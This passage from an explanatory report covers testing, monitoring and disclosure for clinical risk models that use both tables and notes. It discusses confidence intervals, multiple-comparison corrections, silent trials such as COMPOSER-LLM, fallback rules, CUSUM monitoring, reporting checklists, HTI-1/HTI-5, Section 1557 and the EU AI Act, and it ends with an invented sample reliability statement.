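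The simple formula is also unreliable in very small cells. If a model flags 9 of 10 patients with the outcome, the formula gives an interval from 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for sensitivity, stays between 0% and 100% and here runs from 60% to 98%.

Pooling merges cells that the hospital has reason to think are alike, such as patients whose notes are missing because of the same software delay. A hierarchical estimate instead keeps every cell but pulls its result toward the overall average, with a stronger pull on smaller cells:

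estimate = *w* × cell result + (1 − *w*) × overall result, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance in true sensitivity between cells, and σ² is the sampling variance of the cell's own result. Suppose overall sensitivity is 75% and true values typically differ from it by 8 points. If the model flagged 5 of 10 patients in a cell, the estimate for that cell is 69%. If it flagged 100 of 200, the estimate is 53%.

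Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version, which fits a regression to the results from all the cells and estimates each group's performance partly from groups that share an attribute with it. It was considerably more accurate than treating each cell separately, especially for small groups, but it has a drawback for this report's question. To estimate sensitivity for older Hispanic women without notes, such a method would rely on data from other Hispanic women and other patients without notes. It would therefore tend to assume that losing the notes harms performance about equally in every group, which is one of the things the test is meant to check. The regression can include combined effects, but a cell of six patients will rarely provide enough data to detect one.

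A hospital should publish the raw count next to any pooled estimate. If the interval is too wide to support a decision, the hospital should enter "performance unknown" in the table. It can then collect more data, or keep the model's output from influencing these patients' care until it has more.

### Many comparisons at once

Five groups and four availability patterns make 20 combinations, and four measures for each make 80 results. If the hospital compared each result with a reference at the usual 5% significance level, it would expect about four false findings even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

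The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 80 tests, a result is significant only if its *p*-value is below about 0.0006. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses this correction when comparing each group with all other patients. The correction produces few false alarms but misses many real gaps between groups.

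The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false findings among the results it flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps. The evaluator sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its position divided by *m*, and flags that result and all those before it. With five *p*-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure therefore flags the first three results, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

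A difference between patient groups may not be significant simply because the groups are too small. If two groups each include 50 patients with the outcome and sensitivity is near 75%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap in sensitivity only if the gap is about 24 percentage points or more. Roy and colleagues recommend judging each gap against this minimum. In their synthetic data, the number of significant findings for an attribute correlated more strongly with the gap relative to the minimum (rank correlation 0.78) than with the gap itself (0.56). *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) also recommends that audits report statistical power and corrections for multiple tests along with the estimates.

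A safer rule is for the hospital to set a minimum sensitivity, say 65%, and approve the model for a cell only if the whole interval lies above it. A lack of data then makes approval less likely instead of more likely. A model with a measured sensitivity of 75% would fail with 50 outcomes, since the interval starts at 63%, and pass with 288, since it starts at 70%.

Pass-or-fail verdicts close to a limit are fragile. *Same Model, Different People* ran identical models under different numerical settings. Of the 17 fairness verdicts whose interval included the 5-point limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

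The evaluator can also check the test itself by planting a fault. Roy and colleagues' tool for diagnosing the cause of a gap was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong columns to examine, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, without warning. A hospital could hide half of one group's notes in a copy of the test data and check whether its own procedure detects the fault.

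### Repeating the test at another hospital

The second hospital should test the model unchanged, with the same weights and threshold. Performance there can be better or worse. Jandoubi and Akhloufi describe a cardiac arrest model, built on tables and vital signs, that had an AUROC of 0.85 in the Boston data, 0.81 in eICU and 0.945 at a hospital in Taiwan.

The table of groups and patterns helps explain such changes. If the first hospital resembles group A in the invented example, and the second differs only in that 70% of patients with the outcome have notes, instead of 90%, overall sensitivity falls from 77.5% to 72.5%. The second hospital could reverse this drop by getting notes into the system sooner. If sensitivity had fallen within the table's cells, the cause would more likely be different patients, different ways of writing notes, or different measurements.

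Sample size can also depend on the decision the second hospital faces. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) calls for enough patients to be 90% confident that the strategy with the highest net benefit in the sample is also best for the population. For a combined model, the strategies compared would include using tables alone.

### Silent trials

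In a silent trial, the model runs on live data and the hospital stores its predictions without showing them to clinicians. The trial tests things that past records cannot. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, these include whether inputs arrive reliably, whether the pattern of missing data changes in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends that hospitals also measure net benefit and results for subgroups.

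The trial of a combined model should log whether and when each data source arrived. Extracting the same patients' records again a few weeks later then shows how many notes eventually appeared in the record but arrived too late for the prediction.

There is no standard method for testing a model before clinical use. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported measures like AUROC, but far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians found in the patients. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes CANAIRI, a collaboration that focuses on this kind of local testing.

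Silent trials are often too small to compare patient groups. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay, and the trial covered 1,052 admissions. An outcome with an 8% rate would have occurred about 84 times. That is enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 9 percentage points for all the children together, but estimates for individual patient groups would be less precise.

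Asking staff for their own predictions is also useful. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* did this at six emergency departments in New York in September and October 2024, where nurses and a model each predicted at triage which patients the hospital would admit. Even a model with a good AUROC may add little if it mostly flags patients whom nurses already worry about.

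### COMPOSER-LLM in two emergency departments

The most detailed silent trial of a system that uses both tables and notes comes from the University of California San Diego. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis from tables up to four hours ahead.

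COMPOSER calculates a risk score every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert whatever the notes contain. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model, Mixtral 8x7B, searches the notes for signs and symptoms, and a separate calculator uses them to rank 19 possible conditions. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. The system calls the language model only for these uncertain cases, about 10 times a day.

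The silent trial ran in two emergency departments from May 1 to June 15, 2024, and covered 754 visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis.

| | COMPOSER, tables only | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms every two hours in a 20-bed unit | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The notes did not help the system find more patients with sepsis, but they removed about three quarters of the false alarms. The results were close to those on records from late 2023, where sensitivity was 72.1% and 52.9% of alerts were correct. This is encouraging because the language model was using notes that doctors had not finished during the live run.

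Three features of the study's design make its results look better than they would be on a ward. The study included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once, so it did not count patients with sepsis who never reached that score as missed cases. The system made predictions only when a patient had at least one note or imaging report. Finally, an alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. Since the system sends alerts based on the top five, nurses could see more false alarms than the study reports.

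Some of the false alarms may still have been useful. Two doctors, both study authors, reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time.

The main results do not break down performance by age, sex or race, or show how the system performs without notes. The trial was too small to estimate performance precisely by race. About 10 of the 139 patients with sepsis were African American and 6 were Asian. A sensitivity of 71% would have had a confidence interval of roughly ±28 points among the African American patients, compared with ±12 among the 58 women. Testing performance for each combination of available data sources would have required a much longer trial.

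### Fallback rules

Before launch, the hospital should decide what the system will do for each combination of available and missing data sources. In the invented table above, a rule to use the tables-only model for patients without notes would raise sensitivity from 77.5% to 78.5% in group A and from 65.2% to 69.2% in group B, shrinking the gap from 12.3 to 9.3 percentage points.

A fallback model that receives only tables in use can still learn from notes during training. *Multimodal Training to Unimodal Deployment* (2026) used a model with access to both tables and notes as the teacher for a model that had only tables. The tables-only model reached an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.656 for one trained on tables without a teacher, although the confidence intervals overlap. The teacher's AUROC was 0.985. A fallback this much weaker than the main model should carry a label so that clinicians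 do not trust the two equally.

A hospital that waits for the missing source is also using a fallback rule, perhaps without meaning to. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that COMPOSER-LLM's alerts can come late for patients with scores between 0.5 and 0.75, because the language model needs a note. The original COMPOSER sends an alert at 0.6, so a patient with a score of 0.7 and no note would get an alert from the old system but not yet from the new one. A hospital could apply the 0.6 threshold until a note arrives.

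The software should also distinguish between a patient who has no notes and a data feed that has stopped working. Only a patient's lack of notes can carry information about the patient, so when a feed breaks, the system should switch to a model that does not use the pattern of missing data as a predictor.

If too little data remains for any model to use, the screen should show "no prediction", because staff could mistake a blank or a zero for low risk. COMPOSER has a component that rejects records unlike those it was built for, including some with data entry errors. The silent trial is a good time to rehearse all of this by switching off the note feed for a day.

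### Monitoring after launch

A hospital can detect a missing source much sooner than a fall in accuracy. Suppose 200 patients from group B get a prediction each day and 60% of them normally have notes. Chance alone would rarely move the daily share with notes by more than 10 percentage points, so a drop below 50% should trigger an alarm the same day. To notice a fall in sensitivity, the hospital would have to wait for the outcomes and then collect hundreds of them.

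Smaller changes need a method that adds up evidence over time. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this by adding each day's shortfall to a running total *C*:

*C*(today) = max(0, *C*(yesterday) + expected − observed − allowance)

With an allowance of 2 points, a lasting drop from 60% to 55% adds 3 points a day to the running total. An alarm set at 12 goes off on the fourth day, although no single day looked unusual.

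The hospital has to set the alarm level from its own data. When Roy and colleagues used a CUSUM to track gaps between groups in synthetic patients, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random cohort they had generated than on the disease. A level that suited one cohort did not work for another. The hospital should also track each group separately, because a small group can lose most of its notes without much effect on the overall figure.

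Accuracy becomes harder to measure once clinicians act on the predictions. If a model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 flagged patients would die without the alerts, and the alerts lead to treatment that saves 10 of them, only 30 die and the model appears to overestimate risk. Recalibrating it on these results would lower the predicted risks of the patients whom the alerts help. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomized comparisons where feasible, since these can show whether the alerts improve outcomes.

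It is unclear how often hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found many proposals for who should oversee a model and when to withdraw it, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire models in routine practice.

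## What must be reported, and to whom

A hospital can test a model on its own patients to learn how well it works for each group, with and without notes. Otherwise, a hospital that buys a model or reads about one in a journal depends on what the developer or researchers disclose. Reporting guidelines for researchers are voluntary unless a journal requires them. Developers and hospitals have legal duties, but the main US disclosure rule for developers is about to lapse.

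### What the guidelines cover

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends TRIPOD+AI to language models. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions to help readers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, which concern datasets instead of models.

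The table lists the items that bear on patient groups and missing data, with their numbers.

| Guideline | Patient groups | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Known health inequalities (3c); whether data preparation and outcome assessment were alike across groups (7, 8a); updates for particular groups (12f); fairness methods (14); differences between demographic groups (20b); performance in key subgroups (23a); fairness in the interpretation (25) | How researchers handled it and why they left data out (11); how much was missing (20b); its effect on the results (26); what to do about unavailable inputs in use (27a) |
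| TRIPOD-LLM | Whether data preparation was alike across groups (5d); fairness in the interpretation (19a); known problems of representation and bias (19c) | How researchers handled it and why they left data out (5e); known problems of missingness (19c); what to do about unavailable inputs in use (19e) |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether the patients are representative (1.3); whether inputs and outcomes had the same definitions and preparation for everyone (2.1, 2.2, 3.2) | Whether inputs exist when the model makes its prediction (2.4); whether the analysis handled patients with missing data appropriately (4.3) |
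| STANDING Together | Which groups are present or absent (1.2a); how attributes were recorded and how many are unknown (1.2b); groups at risk of worse outcomes (1.2c); differences in measurement (1.3d) | Its amount, nature and causes, especially where they differ between groups (1.3c) |

Item 23a of TRIPOD+AI covers performance estimates with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)". Researchers could treat patients without notes as a key subgroup, but the item does not require this. Item 27a is more relevant to a missing source because it covers how users should handle unavailable inputs. But a developer can satisfy it by writing that the software replaces missing notes with zeros, without measuring the effect on sensitivity. The item also applies only to studies that develop a model, so a hospital that tests someone else's model can complete the checklist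 without it.

TRIPOD-LLM has the opposite limitation. Its item on unavailable inputs applies only to studies that evaluate a language model, and its performance item (17) does not mention subgroups. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote it for text-only models, though they recommend it whenever a language model is a primary component. Researchers who study a system like COMPOSER-LLM, which uses both tables and notes, would do best to complete both checklists. *REporting checklist for FoundatIon and large laNguagE models* (2026) describes a newer checklist, REFINE, which covers models that use text, images and structured data.

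With PROBAST+AI, the reader instead answers each question on a scale from yes to no, then rates the risk of bias in four areas (participants, inputs, outcome and analysis). For a study that predicts death in hospital from discharge summaries and includes only patients who have one, the answer to question 2.4 is no, because the summary does not exist at the time of prediction, and the answer to question 1.3 is probably no. A single "no" does not require a rating of high risk, so two readers can rate the same study differently.

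The reader also rates applicability, or whether the study fits the intended use. For example, a careful test on a complete-case cohort may not fit a hospital where many patients lack notes. Moons and colleagues cover fairness in the guidance on answering the 34 questions, but none of the questions is directly about results by group.

Recommendation 1.3c of STANDING Together is the only item in the table that explicitly links missing data to patient groups. If a dataset came with this documentation, a developer could look up how often each group lacks notes and then hide notes at those rates in a masking test.

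The two TRIPOD checklists and PROBAST+AI do not require performance results for a model when a whole data source is missing, so researchers could complete all three for a combined model without ever masking a source to test it. The simplest remedy would be to count each combination of available sources as a key subgroup under item 23a.

### How often studies and devices report these results

Many studies omit even basic information. In conference slides, Collins summarizes 228 articles on models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In 64% of them, the researchers did not describe how they handled missing data, and in 78% they did not assess calibration. These were mainly regression models from before the current wave of AI, so the figures may not hold for newer work.

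Studies of language models have similar gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, used the TRIPOD-LLM checklist and found that the studies often gave incomplete information on data handling. Few addressed fairness, bias or how the model would work in practice. Most were not about risk prediction from tables and notes, and there seems to be no comparable count for studies that are.

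Public information about authorized devices is even more limited. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined summaries for 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, so the rest could not give results for those groups. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain. Most of these devices analyze medical images, so the figure is weak evidence about models that use notes.

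### The US rule on model cards

A model card is a short standard description of a model, its data and its performance. In the US, a rule called HTI-1 requires one (ONC, 2024). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies electronic record software, issued the rule.

The reporting duty applies only to developers of certified record software, and only for predictive tools they supply as part of that software, as the law firm Covington explains in *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Hospitals that build their own models and researchers who publish models do not have this duty.

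Since January 2025, these developers have had to provide 31 pieces of information about each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. The post does not list missing data as a separate category, although a developer could mention it under known limits. Healthcare Dive reports that the information goes to a limited set of users at the hospital, not to patients or the public.

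In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and end the model card requirement. The final version of October 26, 2026 removes only 14 criteria, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as much less sweeping than the proposal. But Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it still ends the model card requirement. The final rule also ends the related duty to manage the tools' risks.

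HTI-5 is final but, as of early December 2026, not yet in force. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, which was scheduled for October 28. Most of the rule therefore takes effect on December 27, 2026, and a few provisions on January 1, 2027. Until then, the model card requirement remains in the regulations.

### What hospitals owe patients under Section 1557

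Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under this law covers "patient care decision support tools", which include risk models. From May 1, 2025, the rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure one of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination each tool poses.

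Nearly all clinical risk models use age, so the duty applies to most of them. Notes complicate it because a model may still be able to infer race from them after a developer removes race from the tables. No single input then measures race, and a hospital that checks only the list of inputs could overlook the problem. The general prohibition on discrimination still applies to decisions that staff make with the model.

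The rule does not specifically require hospitals to test a model with a data source missing or to publish results by group. A hospital that knows its notes are missing more often for one group still has good reason to run such a test, because its efforts would be hard to call reasonable without one.

Hospitals need information from vendors to do any of this. Once the model card requirement ends, they will have to get it through contracts. Runquist offers sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it, with a scaled approach for small hospitals and those that serve many low-income patients.

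### When a risk model counts as a medical device

FDA requirements apply to a risk model only if it is a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyze medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decisions and let them review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

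A model that combines tables and notes might therefore qualify, but adding chest X-rays would disqualify it. The last condition is also hard for fusion models to meet, because a doctor can check a score that adds points for blood pressure and age, but not one that a network computes from hundreds of numbers in an embedding.

FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law but does not bind developers. The 2022 guidance on decision support treated software that produces time-critical alerts or a risk score for a specific condition as a device. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation.

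For AI that counts as a device, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers test performance in subgroups, and it includes a sample model card. The guidance is not binding, but device law requires manufacturers to show the FDA that a product is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market, before selling it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on both providers and deployers of AI systems. Providers develop the systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals, use them. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this approval, so many clinical risk models would count as high-risk.

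The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative training and test data, check the data for biases, and identify gaps in it. Where appropriate, their instructions for users must include the system's performance for the specific groups on which it will be used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. A failed note feed is clearly such a fault, although the Act does not require a masking test.

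Deployers must follow the system's instructions, assign people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. They must also ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital controls how quickly its notes reach the model, so this duty could matter when one group's notes are often late. The Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research.

The Act originally set August 2, 2027 as the start date for these duties for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to devices in December 2026. The Act also lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. The original start date for those systems was August 2, 2026, and the Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest.

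The table separates binding law from recommendations.

| Who | Binding law | Recommendations and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | HTI-1 model cards, until HTI-5 takes effect; US device law, if the model is a device; EU provider duties, from their starting dates | FDA guidance; the Commission's proposed delay |
| Hospital | Section 1557, in the US; EU deployer duties, from their starting dates | Contract clauses; testing on its own patients |
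| Researcher | None of the disclosure rules above, unless the researcher also supplies the model for clinical use | TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM, which a journal can make compulsory |

### For and against mandatory disclosure

Supporters of mandatory disclosure point out that a hospital can measure a model's sensitivity on its own patients, but cannot find out which patients the developer excluded from training unless the developer discloses it. When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced model cards, it argued that clinicians needed the same baseline information about every tool to judge its fairness, validity and safety. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, so a single rule had a wide reach.

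Voluntary disclosure also has a poor record, as the reviews of published studies show. Developers with the worst results have the least reason to publish them, and small hospitals have little power to demand them in a contract. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* describes model cards as among the few existing federal safeguards for transparency in healthcare AI.

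ONC argued for dropping model cards on the grounds that they had no demonstrated clinical utility and did not fit the White House's deregulatory policy, according to *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. Compliance also costs money. Pennic gives savings of $1.55 billion for the whole of HTI-5, of which model cards would account for only a part. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of record software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards.

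Developers had been providing model cards for less than a year when ONC proposed to end the requirement, which was too little time to learn much about their effect on patients. The lack of demonstrated benefit is therefore weak evidence against them. A better objection is that a vendor's figures may not apply at a hospital where fewer patients have notes, and a hospital that trusts the card may skip its own test.

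This objection applies much more to performance figures than to facts about how the developer built the model. Only the developer knows what the software substitutes for a missing note, whether training included patients without notes, and whether any input was written after the prediction time. The case for compulsory disclosure is strongest for these facts because they are the same at every hospital and take little effort to write down. Results broken down by patient group and available data sources are more useful when the hospital measures them itself.

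### An example of a reliability statement

A hospital could put the most important facts and results on one page. The statement below is for an invented model, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Ward deterioration model, version 2.1 |
| Purpose | To prompt a nurse to review an adult on a general ward, 24 hours after admission |
| Outcome | Death or transfer to the ICU within the next 48 hours |
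| Not for | Children, maternity patients, or decisions to limit treatment |
| Inputs | Age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results; notes that doctors and nurses signed by hour 24 |
| If notes are missing | The software switches to a model trained on tables alone |
| Alert threshold | Predicted risk above 15% |
| Test | Silent trial at this hospital, January to December 2025, with the model and threshold fixed in advance |
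| Minimum for use | The whole 95% interval for sensitivity must be above 60% |

| Primary language and sources | Stays | With the outcome | Sensitivity (95% interval) | False positive rate | Average predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, with notes | 16,000 | 800 | 78% (75–81%) | 9% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| English, no notes | 2,000 | 100 | 66% (57–75%) | 12% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
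| Other language, with notes | 3,000 | 150 | 74% (67–81%) | 10% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Other language, no notes | 1,000 | 50 | 60% (46–74%) | 12% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| All | 22,000 | 1,100 | 76% (73–78%) | 10% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

- **Masking test:** With notes hidden from patients who have them, sensitivity is 67% (64–70%) for English speakers and 64% (56–72%) for others.
- **Decision:** Nurses see alerts only for patients with notes. For everyone else, they use the ward's existing early-warning score, and the model runs silently.
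- **Who gets no prediction:** 11% of English speakers and 25% of other patients.
- **If the note feed fails:** The ward uses the early-warning score for all patients.
- **Unknown:** Performance for 640 further stays with no recorded language, of which only 28 had the outcome.
- **Next review:** June 30, 2027, or as soon as the share of patients with notes falls by 10 percentage points in either group.

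The overall sensitivity of 76% is well above the hospital's minimum, but both groups of patients without notes fail to meet it, one of them because its 50 outcomes are too few to rule out a sensitivity as low as 46%. The hospital therefore withholds predictions from patients without notes, whatever their language. This still affects patients who speak other languages more, and getting their notes signed sooner would reduce the effect.

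The full version would repeat the results table for patient groups defined by age, sex, race, insurance and major diagnoses. The hospital could give the first page to ward staff and the rest to the committee that approves the model.
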